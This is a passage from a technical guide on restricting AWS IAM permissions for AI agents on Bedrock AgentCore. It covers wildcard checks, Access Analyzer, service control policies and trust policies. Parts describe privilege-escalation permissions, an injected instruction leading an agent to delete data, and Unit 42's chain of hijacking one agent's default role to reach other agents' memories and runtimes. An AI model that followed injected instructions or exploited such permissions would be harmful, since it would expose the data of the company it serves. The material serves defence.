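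Some AWS actions don't support resource-level permissions, meaning a policy can't limit them to particular resources and has to use `"Resource": "*"`. The Service Authorization Reference, AWS's catalogue of every action in every service, lists the resource types each action accepts, and the list is empty for these actions. Agents on AgentCore need several of them. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* uses a bare asterisk for `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken`, which logs in to the store of container images (the packaged programs that AgentCore runs), for four actions that send performance traces, and for `cloudwatch:PutMetricData`, which records measurements. The role limits the last action with a condition that accepts only measurements in the `bedrock-agentcore` namespace.

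These actions belong in their own statement. If `ecr:GetAuthorizationToken`, which needs an asterisk, shares a statement with `ecr:BatchGetImage`, which downloads images, the asterisk applies to both and the agent can download every image in the account. A separate statement also makes it easier for a reviewer to approve the unavoidable asterisks once rather than at every review.

### Checks that match text

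The simplest automated checks look for a pattern in the policy's text. The ready-made AWS Config rule *iam-policy-no-statements-with-full-access* marks a policy non-compliant if it allows full access to at least one service. A policy with `ec2:*` fails, but one with `ec2:Describe*` passes. AWS allows prefixes because they help keep a policy within IAM's size limits, but it allows every prefix, so by AWS's description `dynamodb:Delete*` would also pass. A builder could replace `dynamodb:*` with one prefix for each letter of the alphabet and comply with the rule while keeping the same access.

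The rule evaluates only customer managed policies, which a company writes and can attach to several roles. It doesn't check inline policies, which are written directly into one role, or AWS managed policies such as `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess`. If the contractor saved the invoice agent's policy as a customer managed policy rather than an inline one, the rule flags it for `s3:*` and `dynamodb:*`, but not for allowing calls to every Bedrock model.

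The AWS Config rule reports on policies, so someone has to look up which roles use them. It runs when a policy changes, and only if Config records IAM policies. AWS doesn't offer it in 12 Regions, including Zurich and Spain. By default it also evaluates permissions boundaries. `s3:*` grants nothing in a boundary and may be reasonable there, so a company that uses boundaries should set `excludePermissionBoundaryPolicy` to true.

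A related Config rule, `iam-policy-no-statements-with-admin-access`, also checks customer managed policies, but flags only statements that allow every action on every resource. It is worth having because such a policy clearly grants too much access. But it would pass the invoice agent's policy, which covers only two whole services and one action of a third.

Open-source scanners fill some of the gaps. Prowler, for example, checks for one AWS managed policy, a type of policy the Config rules ignore. According to Prowler's *IAM role does not have AmazonBedrockFullAccess managed policy attached*, the check looks only for that policy, rates it as high severity, and skips service roles. AWS defines a service role as a role that one of its services assumes on a customer's behalf. If Prowler uses the same definition, the check skips nearly every agent role on Bedrock and mainly covers people and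 programs that call Bedrock directly.

The check that Prowler proposed in May 2026 is closer to what agent roles need. A role would fail if it had a full-access managed policy, allowed broad actions on `"Resource": "*"`, or had no permissions boundary. A role that acts on resources in a private network would also need network conditions. The proposal covers Bedrock Agents roles, so a company that uses AgentCore would still need its own version.

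### Checks on what a policy allows

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer includes custom policy checks, which don't depend on how a policy is written. AWS introduced two of them in November 2023. In June 2024 it added checks for public access and for access to critical resources (AWS, 2024). According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, a system called Zelkova translates the policy into logical statements, and solvers then work out whether the policy could allow a given kind of request, without using pattern matching or access logs. `dynamodb:*`, `dynamodb:D*` and a `NotAction` that leaves out only IAM all allow `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, so the checks treat them alike.

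Let A(p) be the set of requests that a policy p allows. The new-access check, `CheckNoNewAccess`, compares two policies and passes only if

A(new) ⊆ A(existing).

The forbidden-access check, `CheckAccessNotGranted`, takes one policy and a set of forbidden requests F, and passes only if

A(p) ∩ F = ∅.

The caller defines F by listing actions, resources, or both. According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted*, listing only actions forbids them on every resource, and listing only resources forbids every action on them. If the caller lists both, the policy fails when it allows at least one of the actions on at least one of the resources.

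| Call | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | The existing policy, the new policy, and their type | `PASS`, or `FAIL` if the new policy might allow something more |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` | One policy, its type, and the forbidden actions, resources or both | `PASS`, or `FAIL` if the policy might allow any of them |

The policy type is either an identity policy, which covers a role's permissions policies, or a resource policy, which covers trust policies and bucket policies. Both calls also return a message and, if the check fails, the number of a statement that caused the failure, counting from zero. They report one faulty statement at a time, so a builder may need to fix the policy and rerun the check more than once. AWS recommends giving every statement an identifier, which the result then includes.

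This command checks the invoice agent's policy for three permissions that the agent should never have:

```bash
aws accessanalyzer check-access-not-granted \
  --policy-document file://invoice-policy.json \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY \
  --access actions=dynamodb:DeleteTable,s3:DeleteBucket,iam:PassRole
```

The check returns `FAIL` and identifies statement 0 as the reason, because `dynamodb:*` and `s3:*` cover the first two. The check also fails a policy when Zelkova can't determine whether it allows the listed access, so a `PASS` is strong evidence that it doesn't, but a `FAIL` is occasionally a false alarm.

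The same call can find resource wildcards. Because the analysis uses only the policies in the request, the resources on the forbidden list don't have to exist. A policy that allows writing to a table nobody has created must reach beyond the tables it names:

```bash
aws accessanalyzer check-access-not-granted \
  --policy-document file://invoice-policy.json \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY \
  --access "actions=s3:GetObject,s3:PutObject,dynamodb:PutItem,resources=arn:aws:s3:::wildcard-probe/x,arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/wildcard-probe"
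```

The invoice agent's policy would fail, and a policy limited to the agent's own bucket and table would pass, even with an asterisk after `incoming/`. Actions that need `"Resource": "*"` cause no false alarms, because the caller leaves them off the list. This use follows from how the check works, but AWS doesn't describe it, so a team should try it on a policy it knows before relying on it.

`CheckNoNewAccess` can compare a new policy with the role's previous version or with a reference policy that sets out the most any role may have. Comparing it with the previous version catches privilege creep, such as an extra action that someone added to fix an access error. But if the first version had `s3:*`, the check won't flag later versions for keeping it. AWS's sample reference policies usually allow everything in one statement and deny the dangerous permissions in another, so a new policy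 fails if it allows any of the denied ones. For a role with a fixed job, the reference can be much stricter. The invoice agent's could list just the four permissions the agent needs.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a release pipeline that runs both checks before deploying anything. When a builder proposes a change to the company's shared code, the pipeline extracts the IAM policies from the template, checks them, and posts any failure as a comment on the proposal. In AWS's example, a builder adds `dynamodb:Delete*` and permission to pass a sensitive role. The policy fails the new-access check because of the role, and it fails the forbidden-access check because `dynamodb:Delete*` covers `dynamodb:DeleteTable`, which is on the forbidden list. The Config rule would not have flagged `dynamodb:Delete*`.

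Builders can also run the checks earlier, in the VS Code editor, on CloudFormation templates, Terraform plans and plain policy files. When someone edits a policy in the IAM console, the console runs only the check that compares it with the existing version. AWS charges for these checks, but the cost would matter much only with a very large number of agents.

Pipeline checks miss roles that someone created by hand. To cover those, a scheduled job can fetch every policy on every agent role and run the forbidden-access check on each. The check takes the text of a policy, so the job can include inline and AWS managed policies, which both Config rules leave out. But the check evaluates each policy separately, so it doesn't account for another policy on the role that grants the same access, or for a permissions boundary that makes a failing policy harmless. It also can't determine whether an account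 belongs to the company's organisation, so it can't compare policies on conditions that depend on membership.

### What a service control policy can block

A company can't use an AWS service control policy to reject new policies that contain `s3:*` in its agent accounts. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* explains that a policy can test only the information AWS puts into the request context, which the Service Authorization Reference lists as condition keys for each action. The article's example is a firewall rule that opens a server to the whole internet, which a policy can't block because the request context doesn't include the address range.

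AWS lists only tag-related condition keys for `iam:CreatePolicy`, which creates a managed policy, and `iam:CreatePolicyVersion`, which saves an edited one. Neither has a key for the policy's text. `iam:AttachRolePolicy` has `iam:PolicyARN`, which identifies the managed policy being attached, and both it and `iam:CreateRole` have `iam:PermissionsBoundary`, which identifies the role's boundary. Sonrai Security's *AWS Service Control Policies (SCPs)* notes that SCPs have supported the full IAM policy language since September 2025, including wildcards anywhere in an action's name. Administrators now have more ways to write limits, but those limits still can't depend on the text of the policy being saved.

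What remains is useful all the same. A service control policy can forbid the outcome that a wildcard would permit:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NoDestructionByAgents",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["dynamodb:DeleteTable", "s3:DeleteBucket", "iam:*"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "Null": { "aws:PrincipalTag/agent-id": "false" } }
}
```

The condition matches any caller whose role has an `agent-id` tag, so the statement covers every tagged agent role without affecting engineers. If an agent followed an injected instruction to delete the table of bank details, the organisation's limits would block the deletion, whatever the role's own policy allows. Wildcards are useful in a deny statement because `iam:*` also blocks IAM actions that AWS adds later.

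The next statement stops anyone from attaching AWS's broadest managed policies to an agent role:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NoFullAccessPolicies",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnLike": {
      "iam:PolicyARN": [
        "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/AdministratorAccess",
        "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/PowerUserAccess",
        "arn:aws:iam::aws:policy/*FullAccess*"
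      ]
    },
    "Null": { "iam:ResourceTag/agent-id": "false" }
  }
}
```

This depends on names. A builder can copy the text of `AmazonS3FullAccess` into an inline policy, and the statement will have no effect. The strongest of the three limits is therefore a required permissions boundary:

```json
{
  "Sid": "NeedAgentBoundary",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "iam:CreateRole",
    "iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
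    "iam:AttachRolePolicy",
    "iam:PutRolePolicy"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotLike": {
      "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::*:policy/agent-boundary"
    }
  }
}
```

A request with no boundary also matches `StringNotLike`, so AWS refuses it. Including `iam:PutRolePolicy`, which writes inline policies, stops anyone from adding permissions to an existing role until the role has the boundary. Like the tag rules, the statement works best in accounts that contain only agents. Further deny statements have to stop people from removing the boundary or editing the `agent-boundary` policy. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a service control policy that uses a similar technique to protect the company's managed roles against new policy attachments and the removal of boundaries.

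The boundary lists the actions that agents may use at all, for example:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject",
    "dynamodb:GetItem", "dynamodb:PutItem", "dynamodb:Query",
    "bedrock:InvokeModel",
    "logs:CreateLogStream", "logs:PutLogEvents"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

With this boundary, the invoice agent's role can no longer delete a table, although its policy still has `dynamodb:*`. AWS recommends boundaries on all agent roles because the limits still apply if someone changes a role's policies. But a boundary shared by many agents can't easily keep each one out of the others' tables. The invoice agent could still overwrite rows in every table in the account, because each table has some agent that needs to write to it, and the shared boundary must allow that.

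Controlling who writes policies is the closest option to banning wildcards. A service control policy can deny `iam:CreatePolicy`, `iam:CreatePolicyVersion` and `iam:PutRolePolicy` to everyone except the deployment role, and the pipeline behind that role can run the Access Analyzer checks on each policy before deploying it. Companies also have more room for such statements than before. Towards the Cloud, a site with guides to AWS, reports that since 15 May 2026 an administrator can attach ten service control policies to each account, up from five, and that each can hold 10,240 characters.

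### The default role of the AgentCore starter toolkit

A default role that AWS's starter toolkit created is a good test for all these checks. The toolkit is a command-line program that deploys an agent to AgentCore and creates a role for it unless the builder names an existing one. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined the default role. Palo Alto Networks sells security products for AI agents.

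The role's permissions covered every resource of four kinds in the account:

- **Memory.** AgentCore stores an agent's conversations and longer-term context in a memory resource. The role could read and alter any agent's memory, provided the caller knew its identifier.
- **Code interpreters.** These run code that an agent writes, and each runs under a role of its own. An agent with the default role could use any interpreter and so act with that interpreter's permissions.
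- **Container images.** The role could download every image in the account, including those of programs unrelated to AI. Images contain source code and often settings.
- **Runtimes.** The role could start any other agent, including one with more access than its own.

Unit 42 showed that these permissions are more dangerous together, because an image can contain the memory identifier that would otherwise protect another agent's conversations. It called the result "Agent God Mode", which slightly overstates the problem, since the wildcards it describes cover AgentCore and the image store but not buckets or databases in general. How much further an attacker could get would depend on what the account's other agents and interpreters were allowed to do. An attacker would first have to take over one agent, but it is reasonable to plan for this because many agents read text from outsiders. A customer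 with one badly defended agent might then lose the data of all the others.

Unit 42 reported the role to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS said the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December, and gave clarifications on 28 January 2026. It treated the matter as a documentation issue and added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing. Its security team told Unit 42 that the roles don't follow the principle of least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". But builders who don't read the documentation will miss the warning, and the toolkit was meant to let them skip such details.

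AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects, but it gave a similar warning about the policies this tool creates. The sample role in AWS's current documentation has no permissions for memory, code interpreters or other runtimes, which removes three of the four problems. It still lets the agent download images from every repository. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit's own guide, recommends naming the agent's repository in production, though the guide's sample role doesn't do so.

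Roles created by the toolkit are easy to find, because their names always begin the same way:

```bash
aws iam list-roles --query "Roles[?starts_with(RoleName, 'AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime-')].RoleName"
```

A general scan would probably miss them. The results below are inferred from each check's documented scope and Unit 42's description of the role, not from running the checks.

| Check or limit | Likely result | Reason |
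|---|---|---|
| Config rule for full access | Reports nothing | The policy appears to be inline, and it lists its actions one by one |
| Config rule for administrator access | Reports nothing | The same |
| Prowler's `AmazonBedrockFullAccess` check | Reports nothing | The role has a different policy, and the check skips service roles |
| Prowler's proposed check | Doesn't cover the role | It covers Bedrock Agents, and the role belongs to AgentCore |
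| `CheckNoNewAccess` against the previous version | Passes | Later versions are no broader than the first |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` with a list of destructive database and storage actions | Passes | The role can't delete tables or buckets |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted` with an invented memory resource | Fails | The role's wildcard covers every memory |
| Service control policy against full-access policies | No effect | The toolkit attaches no such policy |
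| Service control policy requiring a boundary | AWS refuses to create the role | The toolkit's guide describes no way to set a boundary |

The toolkit's guide suggests that the policy is inline. The IAM permissions it lists for builders who run the toolkit include writing an inline policy but not creating a managed one.

The checks that report nothing are designed to look for too many actions, but this role has a modest list of actions on too many resources. Most of the excess is access to other agents, which a scanner written for ordinary programs would not be expected to check for. Only the required boundary and the check with an invented resource would do anything about the role, and somebody has to set up both with agents in mind. The rules from the previous section that refuse untagged roles would also stop the toolkit unless it sent all five tags.

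If the toolkit is refused, the builder may reuse an existing role, which brings the problems of sharing one. Separate accounts avoid much of this, since the wildcards reach only as far as the account. AgentCore can also protect the resource itself. Jinno noted in March 2026, in *I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, that a memory can have its own policy. A deny in that policy could block every role except the agent's own, even if another role's permissions policy covers all memories.

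### Permissions that are dangerous without a wildcard

Some policies contain no asterisks but still let an agent reach almost anything, most commonly through role passing. When someone starts a Lambda function, a virtual machine or an AgentCore agent, they choose the role it will run under, and AWS requires them to have the `iam:PassRole` permission on that role. If an agent's role can pass a more powerful role to a service and start a program there, the agent controls a program with the more powerful role's permissions. A policy that allows this may look precise because it names only one action, one role and one service.

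Most agents don't need to pass a role. The ones that do are usually coding and deployment agents, which work with a builder's permissions, so the builder's policy is the one to examine. AWS's managed policy for AgentCore builders lets them pass only roles whose names match a set pattern, so they could also pass a powerful role if someone gave it a matching name.

The policy that the starter toolkit's guide asks builders to attach goes further. It lets the holder create roles with `BedrockAgentCore` in their names, write any inline policy into them, and pass those whose names begin with `AmazonBedrockAgentCore`, with no condition on which service receives them. Unless a service control policy or a required permissions boundary prevents it, the holder can therefore create a role with full access to the account and run code under it, which in effect makes them an administrator. A coding agent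 that uses the builder's credentials, as Kiro did at Amazon, gets the same access.

Role passing is one of several such permissions:

| Permission | What the holder can gain |
|---|---|
| `iam:PutRolePolicy` or `iam:AttachRolePolicy` on its own role | Any permission, by granting it to itself |
| `iam:CreatePolicyVersion` on a policy that its role uses | The same, by editing the policy |
| `iam:UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` on a stronger role | The right to assume that role, by changing who may |
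| `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` on one function | The permissions of the function's role |
| `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeCodeInterpreter` on one interpreter | The permissions of the interpreter's role |

None of the text checks above is designed to find these, since each is a single named action on what may be a single named resource. `CheckAccessNotGranted` finds them if they are on the forbidden list, and the first three should be on every company's list for agents. The last two are harder to forbid, because some agents need them. The danger depends on the role that the function or interpreter runs with. A check that analyses one policy at a time can't compare two roles, so somebody has to look up the second role and decide whether the agent should have its access.

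Another such permission, `bedrock-agentcore:GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId`, lets an agent act for the wrong user. It issues a token for any user identifier the caller supplies, without checking proof that the user signed in. AWS advises that production systems receiving signed tokens from their users explicitly deny this action and allow only the version that requires a signed token. The sample execution role in the same AWS documentation allows both actions.

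## Finding agent roles and resources open to outsiders

The checks for wildcards cover what a role may do, not who may use it. In the invented invoice case, the contractor who built the pilot can still let anyone in his account assume the role. Searching CloudTrail for outsiders using the role may miss this access because the log records only what has already happened. If the contractor has never come back, the search finds nothing, even though he could still return and use the role.

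IAM Access Analyzer's external-access analysis checks each resource's policy to determine whether a request from outside the zone of trust could succeed, even if nobody has ever made one. The zone of trust is the account or organisation whose members the analyser treats as insiders. AWS says that the analysis uses no access logs and no information about the outside account, such as its users, roles or service control policies. A policy that grants access to an outside account therefore produces a finding even if that account has no users. That seems right, because someone could create a user there later.

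A finding shows that the contractor can get in, so a company that discovers an old opening should also check CloudTrail to see whether he has.

### From a policy to a formula

The analysis rests on Zelkova, the same system behind the custom policy checks. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described it in 2018. Zelkova represents a request by variables, chiefly the principal p, the action a and the resource r, and turns each policy statement into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the statement matches. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the allow statements and D₁, D₂ and so on the deny statements, the whole policy becomes

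(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

which means that some allow statement matches and no deny statement does. The invoice agent's trust policy has one allow statement and no deny, so its formula is short:

a = "sts:AssumeRole" ∧ (p = "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com" ∨ p is in account 444455556666)

The test for outside access adds the requirement that p lies outside the zone of trust. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then either finds such a request or proves that none exists. Here, p can be any user in the contractor's account, so outsiders have access.

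The solver works from the constraints, for example that a string must begin with `cs2` and contain `/Exam`. Trying requests one by one would be impractical with 10¹² possible account numbers. Wildcards make the problem very hard in theory, but Backes and colleagues found that 99% of a million randomly chosen policy questions took less than 160 milliseconds. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. If none finishes in time, it returns "unknown".

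One of their examples shows why a text search is a poor substitute. A message queue's policy lets anyone send messages, on condition that `aws:sourceArn`, the resource the message comes from, is one named topic. With the operator `ArnEquals`, the queue is safe. With `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, the condition becomes

the request has a source ARN ⇒ the source ARN is the topic

and this also holds when the request has no source ARN at all. Anyone in the world can then send messages to the queue. Both versions contain the right key and the right value, and a reviewer skimming the policy would probably pass both. Zelkova marks only the second as open.

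### From a formula to readable findings

Knowing that outsiders have access doesn't tell the company whom to shut out, so the analyser has to describe everyone who has access in few enough statements for a person to read. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, 2020) explains how Access Analyzer, launched in December 2019, does this. The tool starts with the broadest possible description of a request and splits it into narrower ones only where necessary.

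Their worked example is a policy with two conditions, on the private network a request comes from and on the caller's organisation. The policy allows requests from network A or B and requests from organisation 2. It denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. At each step, Zelkova determines whether the policy allows some request that fits the description but none of the narrower descriptions beneath it:

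| Description | Such a request exists? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any network, any organisation | No | Split into the next four |
| Network A, any organisation | Yes | Becomes a finding |
| Network B, any organisation | No | Split further |
| Any network, organisation 1 | No | Split further |
| Any network, organisation 2 | Yes | Becomes a finding |
| Network B, organisation 1 | Yes | Becomes a finding |

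The search skips combinations that an existing finding already covers, such as network A with organisation 1. It produces three findings in six queries. Checking every combination would have taken nine queries and produced five findings, three of which together cover the same access as the single finding "network A".

The findings cover every request the policy allows, so if every finding is acceptable, the policy is too. They can cover slightly more than the policy allows. For example, the finding for organisation 2 includes its requests from network B, which the policy denies. The paper reports tests of the method on 165 of the more complex policies in a sample from real use. For 64% of them, the number of findings was at most a fifth of the number of possible descriptions, and all but one policy took under 430 milliseconds per finding.

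The search is shorter for the invoice agent's trust policy. The first description, any caller at all, fails because only two parties can assume the role. The next, any caller in account 444455556666, succeeds and becomes a finding. If the contractor had written an asterisk as the principal, the search would have stopped at the first description and reported that anyone can assume the role.

AWS labels that kind of finding public. A policy can open a resource to nearly everyone without a bare asterisk, so the label needs a definition. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) describes the definition behind AWS's feature for blocking public access. Under that definition, a policy should name a limited number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and it is public if it grants access to anyone else.

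Language models have been unreliable at working out which requests a policy allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested them on 587 AWS policies. For each policy, a model had to predict the outcome of 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. Reasoning models were right 59.1 to 67.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They explained the same policies fluently, which makes the errors easy to miss. The best of them was Grok 3, which is now old, and newer models may do better, but an exact method exists and takes less than a second. Models were more useful for shortening an exact description of the allowed requests, which the researchers derived separately. They rejected the short version if it strayed too far from the exact one. People who used the result to review policy changes got 93% right on the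 hardest task, compared with 39% without it.

### The invoice agent's finding

An administrator creates an analyser once, and can then list its findings on roles:

```bash
aws accessanalyzer create-analyzer --analyzer-name outside-access \
  --type ORGANIZATION --region eu-west-1

aws accessanalyzer list-findings-v2 --analyzer-arn <arn> --region eu-west-1 \
  --filter '{"status":{"eq":["ACTIVE"]},"resourceType":{"eq":["AWS::IAM::Role"]}}'
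```

For the invented role, the finding would contain roughly this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Resource | `arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/invoice-agent-role` |
| Outside principal | Account `444455556666` |
| Access | `sts:AssumeRole` |
| Public | No |
| Status | Active |

If the company removes the contractor's account from the trust policy, the finding's status changes to Resolved. AWS also lets builders preview the findings a policy would cause before they deploy it.

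The finding doesn't show how much damage the contractor could do. A role that can read only one public weather file would produce the same five lines. A reviewer has to read the finding together with the role's permissions policy, starting with the roles whose `risk-tier` tag is high. In this case the wildcards make the outside access more dangerous, because whoever assumes the role gets those permissions too.

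The trust policy's other line, which names AgentCore, produces no finding because the analyser doesn't currently report AWS's own services. Most agent roles have such a line, so reporting these lines would produce many findings that nobody would act on. But even when the analyser reports no findings, it hasn't checked this part of the trust policy.

### Services and the confused deputy

AgentCore uses the same name, `bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com`, for every customer. The invoice agent's trust policy accepts that name with no conditions, so nothing in the policy itself stops AgentCore from assuming the role on behalf of another customer. This could allow a confused deputy attack, in which someone without access tricks a more privileged program into using its access for them. Trend Micro's *Cross-Service Confused Deputy Prevention for AgentCore* (2026), a rule in the security company's scanning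 product, rates the missing conditions as high risk. It describes the attack as possible but cites no case of it.

The defence is to state whose work AgentCore must be doing:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "Service": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com" },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333" },
    "ArnLike": {
      "aws:SourceArn": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:111122223333:*"
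    }
  }
}
```

`aws:SourceAccount` is the account that AgentCore is acting for, and `aws:SourceArn` is the particular AgentCore resource. The pattern above accepts every AgentCore resource in the company's account in one Region. A builder who knows the runtime's full ARN can use it instead of the pattern, so that no other agent in the account can run under the role. That would prevent role sharing, which tags can only reveal. The runtime's identifier doesn't exist until someone creates the runtime, so the builder starts with the pattern and narrows it afterwards.

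The service should have its own statement. In the invoice agent's policy, it shares one with the contractor's account, so any conditions added there would apply to both. An ordinary caller's request has no source account, so a condition on the source account would block the contractor and any partner the company meant to keep.

This command lists the roles that trust AgentCore and don't mention a source account:

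```bash
aws iam list-roles --query 'Roles[?contains(to_string(AssumeRolePolicyDocument), `"bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com"`) && !contains(to_string(AssumeRolePolicyDocument), `"aws:SourceAccount"`)].RoleName'
```

This check is a text search, so it passes a role whose condition names the wrong account or uses `ForAllValues`, and it flags a role whose condition key is in a different case, which AWS would accept. It is good enough for a first sweep, but somebody should read the trust policies of the high-risk roles in full.

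### Roles trusted by an outside identity provider

Agents that run outside AWS often get in through an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users by issuing signed tokens. Suppose the same invented company also has a coding agent that runs as a job on a hosted build service, `ci.example.com`. AWS exchanges the job's token for temporary credentials under this statement:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
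  "Principal": {
    "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/ci.example.com"
  },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "ci.example.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com" }
  }
}
```

The condition on `aud`, the token's audience, requires only that the build service issued the token for use with AWS, and the service issues such tokens to all its customers. The `sub` field, the token's subject, distinguishes one customer's tokens from another's. It might read `project:example-co/coding-agent:branch:main`. If there is no condition on `sub`, or the condition accepts `project:*`, anyone who opens an account at the build service and runs a job there can assume the role.

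AWS treats federated users, people or programs that an outside provider has authenticated, as external, so a reviewer should expect a finding on any role they can assume. The finding appears even when the role has a proper subject condition, because the provider is still outside the zone of trust. A finding that names `ci.example.com` therefore doesn't show whether one project or every customer can get in, and the reviewer has to read the conditions to find out.

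### Account or organisation as the zone of trust

With the account as its zone, the analyser reports every principal outside that account, including those in the company's other accounts, while with the organisation as its zone it reports only principals outside the organisation. The invoice agent's finding appears with either zone if the contractor's account is outside the organisation. If the company had invited that account in for the pilot and forgotten to remove it, only the account-level analyser would report the finding.

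The organisation is the usual choice because it covers all accounts at once and keeps ordinary sharing between them off the list. But it also hides some risky sharing. If a role in a test account can assume the invoice agent's role, a mistake or an intruder in the test account can reach production data, and the organisation-wide analyser does not report that access. If a company keeps its agents in separate accounts, as the tag and boundary rules already suggest, an account-level analyser in each of those accounts is also worth having. Few principals outside an agent account should need to assume its roles, so the list should stay short. External-access analysis is free, but someone has to read the findings.

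Only the organisation's management account, or an account it has delegated this task to, can create the organisation-wide analyser. Any other member account can create one analyser with itself as the zone of trust.

### Which insiders can reach the data

For selected resources, a separate analysis lists the insiders who have access. AWS announced it as a way for security teams to check who can reach data such as card numbers and health records. The two analyses differ in more than direction:

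| | External access | Internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Outsiders that a resource's policy lets in | Users and roles inside the zone that can reach a resource |
| Policies evaluated | The resource's own policy, with any resource control policies | Resource, identity, service control and resource control policies, and permissions boundaries |
| Resources | Every resource of 15 types in the Region | Those an administrator selects, of six types: S3 buckets and directory buckets, DynamoDB tables and streams, and two kinds of database snapshot |
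| Timing | About 30 minutes after most policy changes | Every 24 hours |
| Size limit | None stated | 70,000 users and roles in the organisation |
| Price | Free | A charge for each resource every month |

Analysing policies one at a time can't show who has internal access. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in one account and a bucket in another. The bucket's policy names Ace's account but not Ace, so on its own it appears to give Ace no access. But naming an account lets that account's administrator pass the access on, so if Ace's own policy allows reading the bucket, AWS allows the request. The `root` line in the invoice agent's trust policy works the same way.

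Their model handles this by querying Zelkova separately for the role and for its account, then combining the answers as AWS would. The researchers compared the model with the code AWS runs on about 1,500 combinations of policies, and the two agreed every time. The tests also found two cases that AWS's documentation had not covered. The paper doesn't list internal-access analysis among the uses it describes within Amazon, but the model and that analysis deal with the same problem.

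In the invoice case, the most useful resource to select is the table of supplier bank details. The analysis would list the invoice agent's role among those with access to the table, though the agent has no reason to access it. A wildcard check on the role finds the same excess, but an owner of the data is more likely to understand this result and object. The analysis also accounts for any permissions boundary.

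Internal-access analysis doesn't cover roles as resources, so it can't list who inside the company may assume the invoice agent's role. An analyser with the account as its zone of trust partly fills this gap by reporting principals from other accounts. When outside access passes through a role, a reviewer has to combine findings to trace it. For example, the contractor can read the bank details by assuming the role, but the contractor appears in the role's finding and only the role appears in the table's finding.

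### Blind spots and delays

As of April 2026, AWS's list of the resource types its external access analyser checks includes roles, buckets, tables, Lambda functions, secrets and container image repositories, but no AgentCore resources such as runtimes, gateways or memories. An AgentCore memory can have its own policy, so somebody could share an agent's stored conversations with an outside account and the analyser would not report it. Until AWS adds these types, a company has to list its memories and read their policies itself.

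The analyser covers only the Region where it is created, so a company needs one in every Region it uses. Findings update within about 30 minutes of most policy changes, but they can take up to 24 hours if CloudTrail has trouble delivering its logs or if the change was to a resource control policy. After removing outside access to a resource, a user can request a new scan of it instead of waiting.

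An empty list of findings may mean that no outsider has access, that the first results haven't loaded, or that the analyser has stopped. AWS disables an organisation's analyser if the organisation withdraws the delegation from the account that runs it, and the analyser then produces no new findings. The status page shows this, and checking it monthly takes almost no time.

When the analyser can't determine whether a policy lets an outsider in, it reports a finding. AWS prefers false alarms to missed openings, which is right for agent roles, but reviewers will occasionally investigate access that no one has.

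Outsiders can also influence an agent without having any access, for example through a prompt injection in a supplier's PDF. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) studies a closely related problem among connected devices such as door locks and smoke detectors. An attacker who controls one weak device can affect a stronger one through the devices between them, even when each device's permissions look reasonable on their own. The paper's tool traces such paths for AWS's device service. Access Analyzer's findings on agents show who can access them, but not whose documents they read.

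### The AI Security Best Practices standard

On 30 June 2026, according to AI Radar's *AWS Security Hub CSPM launches AI Security Best Practices standard* (2026), AWS added a set of 31 automated checks for AI systems to Security Hub CSPM. The list in AWS's *AI Security Best Practices standard in Security Hub CSPM* has one for Bedrock, seven for AgentCore and 23 for SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models. The seven for AgentCore are the ones that bear on agents. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets out what each one tests:

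| Control | Fails when | Tests exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| BedrockAgentCore.1 | A runtime uses public network mode | Yes |
| BedrockAgentCore.2 | A gateway doesn't require authorisation from callers | Yes |
| BedrockAgentCore.3 | The company doesn't manage the key that encrypts a memory | No |
| BedrockAgentCore.4 | The same, for a gateway | No |
| BedrockAgentCore.5 | A custom browser uses public network mode | Yes |
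| BedrockAgentCore.6 | A custom browser doesn't record its sessions | No |
| BedrockAgentCore.7 | A custom code interpreter uses public or sandbox network mode | Yes |

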